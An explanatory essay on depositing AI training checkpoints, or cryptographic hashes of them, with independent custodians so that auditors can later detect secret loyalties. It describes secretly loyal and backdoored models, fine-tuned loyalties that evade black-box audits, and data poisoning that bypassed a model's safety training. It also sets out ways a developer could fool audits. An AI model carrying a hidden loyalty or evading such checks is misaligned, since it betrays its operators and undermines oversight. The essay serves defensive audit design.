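# Depositing AI training checkpoints with independent parties for later audits

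## What checkpoints are and why an auditor would want old ones

Checkpoint escrow is a proposed safeguard in which a company training an AI model would give copies of it, saved at different points in training, to an organisation the company does not control. An auditor could then compare the model in use with its earlier states and look for undisclosed changes. In a more modest version, the company would give outsiders only a cryptographic record of each copy. Both versions respond to the worry that someone with power over the training might build a hidden allegiance into a model that governments, companies and armies come to depend on. No single author has set out the whole scheme. Its parts come from work on computer security, auditing and the politics of AI, and they are not always compatible.

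### A training run from start to finish

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Training is the process of finding good values for the weights, starting from random ones. Software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next piece of it (an error called the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next batch.

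The leading companies say little about how they organise training, so the clearest view comes from open projects. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released models, divides the making of its base model into three stages. The first, pretraining, uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The second uses 100 billion tokens of more specialised data. The third uses 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, to extend the length of text it can take in at once. The last two stages together make up roughly three per cent of the total. The result is the base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, because a lot of text on the internet does.

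Post-training is everything after that. It usually includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training strengthens whatever scores well. Customers receive the result of the last round as the deployed model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems change constantly, as the model and the software around it are adjusted, and that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor who arrives two years after the launch examines the latest in a series of models.

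A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment during training, sometimes with the other data needed to resume training. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposed method for verifying that a scientist trained a model as declared, lists the contents of the fuller kind: the weights, the state of the optimizer (the running statistics the training software uses to calculate its next adjustment), the order of the batches, and the state of any random alterations the software makes to the training data. An auditor who only wants to compare two versions of a model needs just the weights, but one who wants to rerun a stretch of training and check that it gives the same result needs the rest as well. An escrow agreement would therefore have to specify which kind of checkpoint is to be deposited.

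Developers save checkpoints for their own use. A long training run will eventually hit a hardware failure, and a recent checkpoint lets engineers resume where they left off. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, add that developers routinely record the loss at each checkpoint, so crude damage to the weights would show up as a jump away from the expected curve. Developers therefore already have the checkpoints they would deposit in escrow, but they decide how long to keep them and who may see them.

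### Secret loyalties

Most of this literature is concerned with one change to a model, a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, when nobody has disclosed this loyalty to the model's operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with enough power. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, summarises the paper in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, where the definition also requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose.

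That condition is hard to apply. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this as an unintended by-product of the information the model had about its own origins. From the outside, such an accident could look much the same as a deliberately instilled loyalty. Old checkpoints might show when in training such a habit appeared, which would narrow the possible explanations, but they would not show what anyone intended.

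Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty applies, from one that stays dormant until a particular password or phrase appears to one that leads the model to check every situation for a chance to help its principal. Action space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from a single action fixed in advance, such as inserting one known flaw into a piece of software, to whatever the model judges would serve the principal best. Banerjee and Aarne use the term more narrowly. For them, a sophisticated secret loyalty is broad on both dimensions, so the model schemes for its principal without needing a trigger, and they call the password cases "basic backdoors". The wider usage suits an auditor better because she does not know beforehand which kind she is dealing with.

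Researchers have already built examples near the narrow end. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned small open models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician under particular conditions, and otherwise to behave almost exactly like the original models. The original models did not have the loyalty, and this is the situation where an old checkpoint may be useful.

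### Why company leaders are among the suspects

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the person most likely to have an AI model made secretly loyal to them is an executive at a leading AI developer, ahead of government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. An executive already has a great deal of power over the company. Writing in April 2025, they thought it would still be very difficult to insert a loyalty into a prominent model in secret, because training a model to deceive takes a lot of technical work that other people would notice. That could change if AI systems come to do most of the research and engineering, since a chief executive could have them insert the loyalty with few humans in a position to see it. Once a company's internal models are loyal, they can pass the loyalty on to the models they help build, and eventually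 to systems that an army buys. Even if the army tests those systems carefully, it would be testing a later generation than the one in which the loyalty was first inserted.

Banerjee and Aarne rank the suspects differently, with nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as only moderately likely. Among insiders, though, they also single out executives, who can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that should catch them. They add that junior researchers have hands-on access to the training systems and attract less attention. Both rankings are based on judgement rather than a count of known cases.

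For checkpoint escrow, whether the culprit controls the archive matters more than how the suspects are ranked. If a foreign intelligence service has poisoned a developer's training data, the developer is a victim with every reason to open its files to an investigator. Its own archive may then be enough, provided the intruders did not also reach the stored checkpoints. But if the chief executive is the culprit, the archive is under the culprit's control. Most of the case for depositing checkpoints with outside parties depends on this second possibility, and a reader who finds it far-fetched will find much of the expense hard to justify.

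### Comparing a model with its past

Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model to find out what training changed between them. Suppose an auditor suspects that a government's purchasing assistant favours a certain shipping company. She takes a reference checkpoint from before the last stage of post-training and gives it and the deployed model the same thousand tenders. If their rankings differ only when that company is bidding, she has learnt roughly when the preference arose and which training data to ask for. She can also compare the models' weights or internal activity if she has what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024) calls white-box access, rather than black-box access, which would only let her put questions and read the replies. Without the older version, she would have to judge from the deployed model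 alone whether someone had planted the preference or it had come from flattering trade journalism in the training data.

Which older version the auditor needs depends on when the model was altered. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route. Outsiders can poison pretraining data by planting text on the public web. They report that a security researcher did this to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 through public code repositories, which let users bypass its safety training. In such a case the base model already has the fault, so comparing it with the deployed model would show no change on that point, and the auditor would need a checkpoint from earlier in pretraining. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it is more of an insider's route, and the auditor would naturally compare the deployed model with the base model. Banerjee and Aarne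 also worry that an attacker could train a doctored model separately and swap it in for the real one. A record of the legitimate weights would be enough to expose that swap.

All of this assumes that the reference checkpoint is what its supplier claims. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tested an audit that compares openly released models with a reference to see whether someone has removed their tendency to refuse harmful requests. It found that a cheater could defeat the audit by naming an already altered model as the reference. The paper proposes requiring a reference that the original publisher has signed, or whose history can be verified with special hardware. A signature works when the publisher is honest and the suspect is a later uploader, but if the publisher is the suspect, its signature shows only that it stands by the file.

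A developer with something to hide could spoil the comparison in several ways. It could train the loyalty into the old checkpoint too, so that the pair agree. It could present a different model as the ancestor. Or it could say that it deleted the file to free up disk space, which may even be true. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, which differ largely in how much the auditor has to take on trust from the company. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit that relies on a checkpoint from the developer's own archive, without independent evidence that it is genuine, belongs near the bottom of that scale.

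### What the record has to be

The three standard properties that computer security tries to preserve are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne apply them to AI models, their data and the machines that run them. The same properties apply, with some adjustment, to an archive of old checkpoints.

A stored checkpoint has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was deposited. This is the easiest property to secure. A hash commitment is a short value computed from a file and given to other parties. If the file changes, the value no longer matches. Forethought recommends computing a hash of a model's weights immediately after training and saving it in several safe places.

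Availability means that the auditor can get the file when she needs it. Banerjee and Aarne think that market forces protect availability fairly well, because a company loses revenue and customers when it has an outage. That reasoning does not extend to old checkpoints, since no customer notices when an intermediate version from two years ago disappears. A hash of the missing file does not help either, because an auditor with only the hash has no checkpoint to compare with the deployed model.

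Confidentiality means keeping the file secret from everyone else. The weights of a leading model are valuable to rivals, criminals and foreign states, and any arrangement that gives an auditor easier access to a copy could also make that copy easier to steal.

A developer could deposit a checkpoint that stays intact, retrievable and secret for ten years but is worthless to an auditor because it has nothing to do with the deployed model. An auditor therefore also needs to check its lineage, meaning whether it is a real ancestor of that model. Repeating the training normally can't settle this. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which presents a model built to make such a check possible, explains that different hardware rounds arithmetic differently, so an honest rerun may not reproduce the same weights, and the difference could hide undisclosed data or a backdoor. Checking lineage can also compromise confidentiality.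 The audit in *ReplayAudit* (2026) reruns selected intervals of a training job, which currently requires the developer to disclose the checkpoints and data for those intervals to the auditor.

There are three views on what to do. The first is that developers should deposit the weights themselves, so that an auditor can obtain the old model even if the company refuses to help. The second is that they should deposit only cryptographic records, which are useless to a thief, and that auditors should rely on the company to produce the matching files. The third is that the effort should go into inspecting the developer's training data, code and internal systems instead, because that is where a loyalty would have to be introduced. The views differ on what a comparison of checkpoints can reveal, whether a developer can fake the record, how much another copy adds to the risk of theft, what storage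 costs, and who could compel a deposit or its release.

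## The case for depositing the weights themselves

An auditor can ask a cooperative developer for old checkpoints. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to query several checkpoints or variants of a model even at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. But a company under suspicion can refuse, agree in principle and then negotiate the confidentiality terms for eighteen months, or report that the file is gone. If the suspect is the chief executive, the checkpoints themselves, not just their hashes, have to be stored somewhere the chief executive cannot reach.

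Brundage and colleagues propose a remedy for refused access that doesn't require a deposit. If a company withholds access without adequate justification, auditors would draw an adverse inference, as they already do in other industries, and independent mediators would settle disputes before they delay the audit. This would put pressure on a company that cares about its audit report, but a guilty executive would probably prefer a bad report to letting auditors examine the archived weights. The remedy also wouldn't tell a ministry whether the model it uses every day is disloyal, to whom, or since when.

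A developer could refuse to make the deposit. But that refusal would come during training, before any customer depends on the model, and outsiders would notice it immediately. Without escrow, outsiders find out whether the company kept its old checkpoints only after something has gone wrong.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) addresses the same difficulty for a different purpose. It proposes a public trust that would supply developers with training data, and it considers how the trust could tell whether a developer had secretly trained the approved model further on other data before deploying it. If the developer rents its computers, their owner can compare the hash of the approved weights with that of the model going into service. That check fails if the developer runs the model on its own hardware, so the paper also considers the case where the trust has an encrypted copy of the final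 weights. According to the paper, the trust can do little to verify which model is in use if only the developer has the weights.

### Testing old models with new methods

Methods for finding hidden behaviour are immature. Lamerton and Roger's narrowly loyal models already get past auditors who can only put questions to them, so an auditor who examines a model at its launch may clear it in good faith. If someone invents a better technique five years later, she can apply it to a stored copy as if the model were new. Sports authorities keep athletes' samples for up to ten years for this reason, and when they retested samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics, they caught dozens of athletes who had passed at the time. (Doping officers collect the samples themselves, though, whereas a checkpoint would come from the suspect.)

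Depositing the weights gives the auditor an advantage. Whoever hid a loyalty in the model was limited to the techniques of that year and cannot hide it better once the file is out of reach, while detection methods keep improving. How much they will improve is uncertain, and some future methods may also need the training data, which a deposit of weights does not contain.

A model that went out of service years ago may still be worth examining. If Forethought is right that a loyal model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build, a problem in the current model may have begun in the retired one.

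### What the developer would hand over, and when

No one has published a complete design for such an archive, but work on related problems covers many of its parts. Banerjee and Aarne write that a comprehensive audit trail requires a snapshot at each step of training. One snapshot of a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A run of 100,000 steps would then produce 200,000 terabytes of snapshots, which is more than any escrow agreement is likely to require.

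A workable deposit would contain a selection of checkpoints, including the base model and the model at the end of each post-training stage, because the developer changes its data and methods at those points. It would also include the version that customers use. Banerjee and Aarne want someone independent to confirm, before each deployment, that the model to be deployed matches an authorised checkpoint, and the custodian could do this when it receives the file. Some checkpoints from between these points would help an auditor work out when, within a stage, a behaviour first appeared.

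The developer should deposit each checkpoint as soon as it exists. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains why in a different setting, where a company fine-tunes its proprietary model for a client who cannot inspect it. The paper requires the company to publish a hash of its base model before any fine-tuning contract exists, since at that point it cannot have prepared an attack on a particular client. Similarly, a developer that deposits a checkpoint the week it is created cannot tailor the file to a question someone asks two years later. This protection is limited, because an executive who wants a model loyal to himself can plan for that from the start and could have the loyalty built into the base model.

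The method also depends on the company not knowing, while it can still cheat, which blocks of the computation the client will later check. A custodian could get a similar effect by asking for the current checkpoint at random moments during training and requiring it within a few hours, which would leave the company little time to prepare a substitute.

Each deposit would consist of the encrypted weights, a hash and some documentation. To rerun any of the training, auditors need more than the optimizer state and batch order that *SciCheck* lists. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking outsourced post-training by rerunning parts of it, requires the model's owner to publish the training data and the number of steps before the work begins, and to fix the update rule and the machines' numerical settings. In checkpoint escrow, the owner is the developer, who might be the one cheating, and the data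 are secret, so the developer would have to seal this material instead of publishing it.

An auditor who does not plan a rerun still needs the weights and the software that assembles them into a working system, and even these basic files can go missing. The evaluation archive for *ReplayAudit* includes 1,689 source files but lists 172 large files of checkpoints and training states only by location and hash. To rerun some of the audits, a reader would need those files, the matching versions of the model and data, and compatible chips and software. Listing files this way is sensible for a research paper, but in five years they may no longer be at those locations. A deposit for later audits should therefore contain the files themselves and a working copy of the software. It should also contain test questions with the model's recorded answers, so that the custodian can check soon after delivery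 that each checkpoint loads and behaves as it should.

Depositing the weights requires a custodian whom both sides accept. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, consider it difficult to find a mutually agreeable third party to audit a model, and often impractical because of the cost. They propose that the developer run the auditor's calculation privately and release the result with a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. This removes the need for a third party, but the developer must still have the weights and be willing to run the calculation. In their example, a copyright holder suspects that a developer has trained on her work, so the two sides are already in dispute when they start looking for someone neutral. With escrow, they would choose the custodian before any dispute arose.

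### How an audit would start and where it would run

The simplest trigger is a schedule. Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly assessments for slow-changing parts of a company, such as its governance, and reviews prompted by events such as training runs, releases and incidents. An escrow agreement could likewise provide for a comparison at every major release. It could also provide for checks on a random selection from the archive each year, so that a culprit could not rely on a model going unexamined just because nobody had complained about it. A court could also order an audit if it had authority over the custodian.

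Whistleblowers are harder to accommodate because an engineer who has seen something odd in a training run must convince an outsider that she works at the company without exposing herself to retaliation. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has designed a digital safe for Psst, an organisation that works with whistleblowers. The safe verifies employment while revealing as little as possible about the person, and it works as an "information escrow" that can store several reports about the same company. An agreement on checkpoints could require the archive to be opened after a certain number of such reports about one model.

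The auditor does not need to receive the files. She could work in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The enclave can also issue a signed statement of what code it is running. Google DeepMind (2026) announced such a pilot on 27 August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts in enclaves on Google's cloud. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. In a loyalty audit, keeping the prompts and responses from the developer matters as much as keeping the weights from the auditor, because a developer that can read the prompts learns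 whom the auditor suspects.

The pilot is encouraging, but it involved one model and prepared sets of prompts. An auditor looking for a loyalty has to compare several models, may want to inspect their internal activity, and will often choose the next test based on the result of the last one. Using an enclave also means trusting whoever designed and made the chips, as a page for the *AViD Workshop 2026* points out. For models or methods that do not fit into an enclave, Brundage and colleagues mention clean rooms, the isolated environments that companies use in mergers to let a small team examine confidential material.

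Enclaves and clean rooms normally depend on the developer's consent. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes an arrangement where the laboratory supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the test, and the auditor receives only the results of a computation they agreed on beforehand. OpenMined's software also has a step for approving what each party submits. If a developer under suspicion had to approve every test, it could block the audit, which escrow is meant to prevent. The custodian would therefore have to supply the weights and approve the auditor's code.

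The auditor could take away scores, examples of answers that differ between versions, and summary measures of the differences inside the models. Limiting the size of her results would give the weights some protection, since a ten-megabyte file cannot hold a two-terabyte model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) goes further and proposes publishing test results in a public registry, with cryptographic evidence of how the auditor obtained them, so that users can check that they are using a compliant model. Publication works for a safety benchmark, but it would be a mistake if the auditor had found the password that activates a backdoor.

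Every deposit also needs rules for deletion, since thieves could target any stored copy. If the agreement sets a fixed date, anyone hiding misconduct knows how long to wait. The agreement might instead require the custodian to keep a deposit while the model, or any model trained with its help, is in use, and for a set number of years afterward. It might also require the custodian to suspend deletion during an audit or a court case. If a developer uses each model to build the next, the custodian could have to keep every deposit for decades.

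### Tang's proposal for checking safety tests

The closest published proposal is *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, a short post of 28 August 2026 by Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister. It concerns the safety tests that companies report when they release a model. Outsiders cannot confirm that the model in the report is the one on sale, or that the test transcript is complete. Operating system makers partly solve this problem by giving each component a hash and using the full list of hashes to identify the product. AI models have no such identifier, so a company could change a model overnight and keep selling it under the same name.

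Tang proposes three steps. The developer would first publish a hash of each deployed snapshot as part of the model's name, and run the model so that the same input always gives the same output, which would let anyone with the file repeat a test. It would then run the tests for its safety report inside an enclave, which would make an unalterable record of the complete transcripts and the hashes of the inputs. Finally, it would place in escrow a file identical to the deployed system, to be opened on a schedule fixed in advance. Tang suggests, for example, opening it once publicly available models surpass this one on every tracked risk. Anyone could then check the hash and the transcripts against the real model. Until then, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs, which demonstrate that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, to show that the model with the published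 hash had produced particular outputs.

Tang proposes putting actual weights in escrow for later verification, which is closer to checkpoint escrow than anything else in print. But Tang's aim is to check whether the company tested the model it released and reported everything, and he does not discuss looking for loyalties. The archive would contain only deployed snapshots and nothing from training, so if the first release was already loyal to someone, an auditor would have no earlier version to compare it with. She could still compare each release with the next, and might catch a loyalty that the developer had added in an update.

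The timing would suit her less well, because a complaint would not get the file opened sooner and the condition in Tang's example might take years to be met. But a schedule fixed in advance leaves the developer with nobody to lobby. Tang does not say who would hold the file.

### Commercial escrow and developers' own archives

Businesses already buy AI escrow, though for a different purpose than audits. Software customers have long worried that a supplier might go bankrupt and leave them with a product that nobody can maintain, so they pay a neutral company to hold a copy. Codekeeper's *AI escrow. Secure your AI stack end to end* describes the same service for AI systems, priced at $599 a month for one application plus a $499 setup fee. The supplier, its customers and Codekeeper sign an agreement, and Codekeeper copies the models, prompts and related software into its vault every day. If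 the supplier becomes insolvent, stops supporting the product or commits a material breach, the customers receive the deposit and run the system themselves. Codekeeper cites Builder.ai, a start-up once valued at $1.5 billion, whose customers had to work out how to keep their applications running after it entered insolvency in 2025.

A customer in that position wants the latest working version, while an auditor wants a series of older ones. The customer also receives the system to use, which no leading developer would accept for its most valuable weights. Codekeeper states that its clients cannot deposit the weights of a model they access through a provider, so a company that builds its product on someone else's model can store only its own additions. For a higher fee, Codekeeper rebuilds the system from the deposit up to four times a year to show that the files work, an industry practice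 worth copying.

Some developers keep old models themselves. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and those in significant internal use, for at least the lifetime of the company. It calls this a small, low-cost first step towards reducing the harm of retiring models. The promise does not mention intermediate checkpoints, and Anthropic keeps the files. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could also arrange for others to take over the weights if it ceased to exist. That would be a step towards outside custody, but its purpose would be preservation, and the transfer would happen too late for audits of the company while it was operating.

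There is no public record of any developer placing its checkpoints with an outside party for later audits. Some open projects have achieved something similar by publishing their intermediate checkpoints for anyone to download, but a company that sells access to secret weights cannot do that.

### A complaint two years after release

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters and deposits 65 checkpoints. Twenty are samples from pretraining and one is the base model. The other 44 come from four stages of post-training, with ten samples and the final model from each stage. The last checkpoint is the version customers use, and for simplicity the developer never updates it. At two terabytes each, the checkpoints total 130 terabytes of weights.

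In a hypothetical case, a ministry uses an AI model to review bids for contracts. Two years after the model's release, a software company loses a contract to supply an electricity grid, and complains. It has noticed from 40 published reviews that the model treats small defects as disqualifying, except in bids from a contractor partly owned by the chief executive of the model's developer. The developer replies that favorable press coverage in the pretraining data must have biased the model toward the contractor, and that the intermediate checkpoints no longer exist in its records. Under the escrow agreement, an independent panel decides whether a complaint justifies an audit, and it finds the 40 reviews sufficient.

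The auditor first checks that the ministry is using the archived model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model in service with that of a reference copy, and in this case the two match. A mismatch would mean that someone had replaced the model after its release, and she would be looking for a different kind of culprit.

She then writes 1,000 pairs of bids that are identical except for the bidder's name, and asks the model to choose. A neutral model would pick the contractor about 500 times, and chance would rarely move that figure by more than 50. The deployed model picks it 710 times. This confirms the complaint, but it doesn't show whether the developer's explanation, or any other, is correct.

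She can use the older checkpoints to find the first one that has the preference. She arranges the 65 deposits in order and tests one near the middle. If it shows the preference, she moves to the earlier half, and if not, to the later half. The search takes at most seven tests, as long as the preference persists once it has appeared. She has to present the task to the early checkpoints as a document to complete. She also tests a few neighbouring checkpoints in case the preference came and went.

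Suppose the base model is neutral, and the preference first appears between the sixth and seventh samples from the third stage of post-training. Those samples are 180 steps apart, in a stage of 2,200 steps. The developer's explanation, that the preference came from press coverage in the pretraining data, now looks weak, because that coverage should have affected the base model too. (If the base model had shown the same preference, the explanation would have gained support, though someone could also have planted the articles.) With white-box access, the auditor can compare the internal activity of the two samples, which may show whether the model is responding to the contractor's name or to something that goes with it.

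An investigation like this would probably take months. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a several-month audit with partial access to a system's internals might cost a million dollars or more, and that continuous audits with deeper access could cost several million a year. At those prices, a panel would have to turn down many complaints.

To find out how the model acquired the preference, the auditor still needs the data for those 180 steps, the code that scored the model's answers and the names of the people who approved the changes. If the deposited documentation includes hashes of the data, she can confirm that the data the developer hands over matches what it declared at the time. If the developer claims to have deleted the data as well, she can report when the preference arose but not who caused it.

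## The case for depositing only cryptographic records

Depositing a checkpoint with an outside party creates another copy of a file that thieves badly want. The developer could instead keep every checkpoint and deposit only its hash, which is a few dozen bytes long however large the model is. The hash is useless to a thief, so any number of regulators, courts and newspapers can hold it. If anyone later alters the checkpoint, it will no longer match the hash. The developer would also lose its best excuse for refusing, since it would not have to trust a custodian with its most valuable asset.

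The clearest statement of this position is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It lists rules for AI that the United States, China and others might agree on in a treaty. One rule would have developers commit all checkpoints, and the training data used between them, to at least one independent body. The draft specifies "committed (not revealed)". The rule is one item in an illustrative list, and the draft is mainly about how rival states could check what each other's data centres are computing.

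### How a hash fixes a file

A hash function turns a file of any length into a value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 works through the file in small blocks and mixes each one into a running 256-bit value. The mixing is so thorough that changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the result.

There are more possible files than possible hashes, so some files must share one. Hashes are secure because such files are hard to find. An outsider replacing a checkpoint would have to match its particular hash, which takes about 2^256 attempts. A dishonest developer has an easier task because it makes both files. It could search in advance for any clean version and any doctored version with the same hash, which takes about 2^128 attempts. A machine computing a billion trillion hashes a second would need about ten billion years to make that many attempts.

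Hash functions become less secure as researchers find better attacks. In 2017, a team from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, which was then 22 years old. A developer that keeps checkpoints for decades should therefore rehash them with a newer function while the old one is still secure, in front of a witness who can confirm that the files match the old record.

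Plain hashes can also leak information about the training data. A publisher, for example, could hash its own book and look for a match among the hashes of the training documents. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each document before hashing it, and revealing that value only when it has to disclose the document. The same search wouldn't work on a checkpoint, because nobody can guess its trillion numbers.

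### One short value for a whole training run

A developer that saved 100,000 checkpoints can use a Merkle tree to deposit one hash instead of 100,000. The software hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until a single value, the root, remains. To show later that a certain checkpoint belongs to the set, the developer gives the auditor the file and 17 other hashes (544 bytes in all), and she uses them to recompute the root. If her result matches the deposited value, the file was in the set, and she has confirmed this without the developer revealing the other 99,999. The developer can build the same kind of tree from the blocks inside one checkpoint, so that if one block is damaged, the auditor can still verify the rest.

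A list of 100,000 checkpoint hashes would fit into 3.2 megabytes, so a developer can record far more checkpoints than any custodian would agree to store. But the hash of a deleted checkpoint is only useful if someone can produce the file again, for instance by replaying the training.

A hash doesn't show its own date, so an independent service has to sign it together with the time. The signature shows that the file existed by then. A public log protects against later tampering because each new entry depends on the earlier ones, and anyone who has kept a recent root hash will notice if the operator removes or rewrites an old entry. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates. Cankaya suggests a related structure for monitoring devices in data centres, so that the monitored party cannot drop records unnoticed before they reach the other party.

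A developer could still log two sets of checkpoints on the same day, one true and one doctored, under unrelated labels, and later open whichever suits it. To prevent this, the agreement would have to allow only one series per model, numbered in order, with the deployed version as the last entry.

### Checking that the file still exists

A hash lets an auditor check that a file she receives is the right one, but she can't tell whether the file still exists until she asks for it. Cryptographers have worked on this problem for customers who rent storage from companies they don't fully trust. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski 2013, first published in 2007) begins with a simple scheme. Before handing over a file, the customer hashes it together with a secret key and keeps the result. Later she reveals the key and asks the storage company for the same hash, which it can compute only from the whole file.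 But each key works only once, and the company has to read the entire file for every check.

Their solution, a proof of retrievability, samples the file instead. The customer encrypts it and inserts blocks of random values, called sentinels, which look like the other blocks. To test the company, she asks for the values at some of the sentinels' positions. If the company has thrown away a fifth of the file, it will have lost about a fifth of the sentinels too, so each one she asks for has a one-in-five chance of exposing the loss. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues get a similar result in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* by attaching a short tag to every block. The company combines the requested blocks and their tags into one small answer, and the customer can repeat the test as often as she likes.

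Suppose a fraction f of the blocks is missing and she picks k blocks at random. Each pick lands on a surviving block with probability 1 − f, so all of them do with probability (1 − f)^k. The probability that she detects the loss is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 460, this comes to about 99%. Ateniese and colleagues give the same example for a file of 10,000 blocks. The formula does not depend on the size of the file, so 460 blocks give the same result for a two-terabyte checkpoint stored in four-kilobyte blocks, where they are less than a millionth of the data. The formula also works for whole files. An auditor who demands 300 checkpoints at random from a very large archive, and receives them all intact, can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% are missing.

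Small gaps are much harder to find. If one block in 10,000 is missing, checking 460 random blocks will reveal the loss less than 5% of the time, and Ateniese and colleagues point out that changing a single bit can ruin an encrypted file. The schemes in both papers therefore add redundant data from which the customer can rebuild small missing parts. Any loss too large to repair is then large enough for sampling to detect. Juels and Kaliski expect their encoding to make the file roughly 15% larger.

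These results assume that the company storing the file cannot predict which blocks the customer will request, and that the customer prepares the file and keeps her keys secret from the company. A developer holding its own checkpoints is both customer and storage company, and if it makes the tags itself, it can make valid tags for blocks it no longer has. A deposited Merkle root solves this problem because the developer has to return each requested block along with its path to the root. The developer can encrypt the checkpoint before building the tree so that the verifier never sees the weights.

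The redundant data are a harder problem. They protect a file only if the person damaging it doesn't know which blocks can replace which others. Ateniese and colleagues hide this by shuffling and encrypting the redundant blocks. A developer that did its own encoding would know which few blocks to delete, so someone else's software would have to encode the file, using a key the developer doesn't have. The developer could also keep the encrypted checkpoint and destroy the decryption key. Juels and Kaliski mention a scheme that covers this, in which the storage company proves that it has the decryption key as well as the file.

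### Proofs about a file that nobody else has seen

Regular proofs of this kind would let outsiders check a promise like Anthropic's to preserve its released models. The company would register a hash when it archives a model, then publish a monthly proof that it still has the matching file. This carries less risk of theft than escrow because it creates no new copy. But a developer could register a file of zeros and pass every test, so someone independent would have to examine the file at the start and confirm that it is the model the developer says it is. Auditors could do this while they have access for safety testing, without taking a copy away.

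Cankaya's design suggests another way to keep false files out of the record. Devices attached to a data centre's network cables would hash the traffic as it passes, so the operator would not choose what to record. Only the hashes would leave the building. The operator would keep the data, and the other side could later demand a random selection of it. To cover training, the devices might have to monitor the links that carry checkpoints to storage, and they would probably have to sample the traffic there because of its volume. They would also receive a stream of bytes rather than separate files, so the operator would have to supply an index matching hashes to files. Some of the equipment does not exist yet, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that engineers could point out its mistakes.

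### Testing a model that stays sealed

If the developer keeps the weights, the auditor needs a way to examine them. Cankaya prefers a sealed room inside the data centre, containing computers trusted by the developer, the verifier and a third party. The computers run the same test, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match. The fallback is a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the developer run the test on its own machines.

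To make such a proof, software translates the calculation into a very long list of small equations in which the weights are unknowns. The developer must show that it has values that satisfy all the equations and match the commitment it lodged. It does this by encoding the equations as polynomials. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at very few points, so a verifier can check a few random points and be almost certain that the whole calculation was correct, without learning the weights.

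ZKAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built in 2024, applied this to training as well as testing. The developer commits to its training data, takes the order of the examples from a public source of random numbers, and proves each training step. It then commits to the final weights and can run the private audits described earlier on the same data and weights. For a small image-recognition network, proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Checking whether a film recommender had suppressed a title cost as little as 42 cents, while an audit that involved training the recommender twice cost $8,456. The system could not handle language models. It also does not protect against poisoned data, since the developer could truthfully prove that it had trained on a poisoned dataset.

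Most of the methods that have since reached language models prove only what a finished model does with a given text, not how it was trained. Even this takes a lot of computation. Wang (2026) calculates in *NanoZK* that proving everything at once for GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million parameters, would require more than a billion equations. NanoZK instead proves each layer separately and uses a chain of hashes to show that the output of one layer is the input of the next. Cankaya reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

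The protocol in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what an auditor of old checkpoints needs. The auditor says what she will measure, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the texts, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The proof can also include a committed reference checkpoint, so the developer could show how two versions score on the same texts. Proving took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but that covers only the model's main operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

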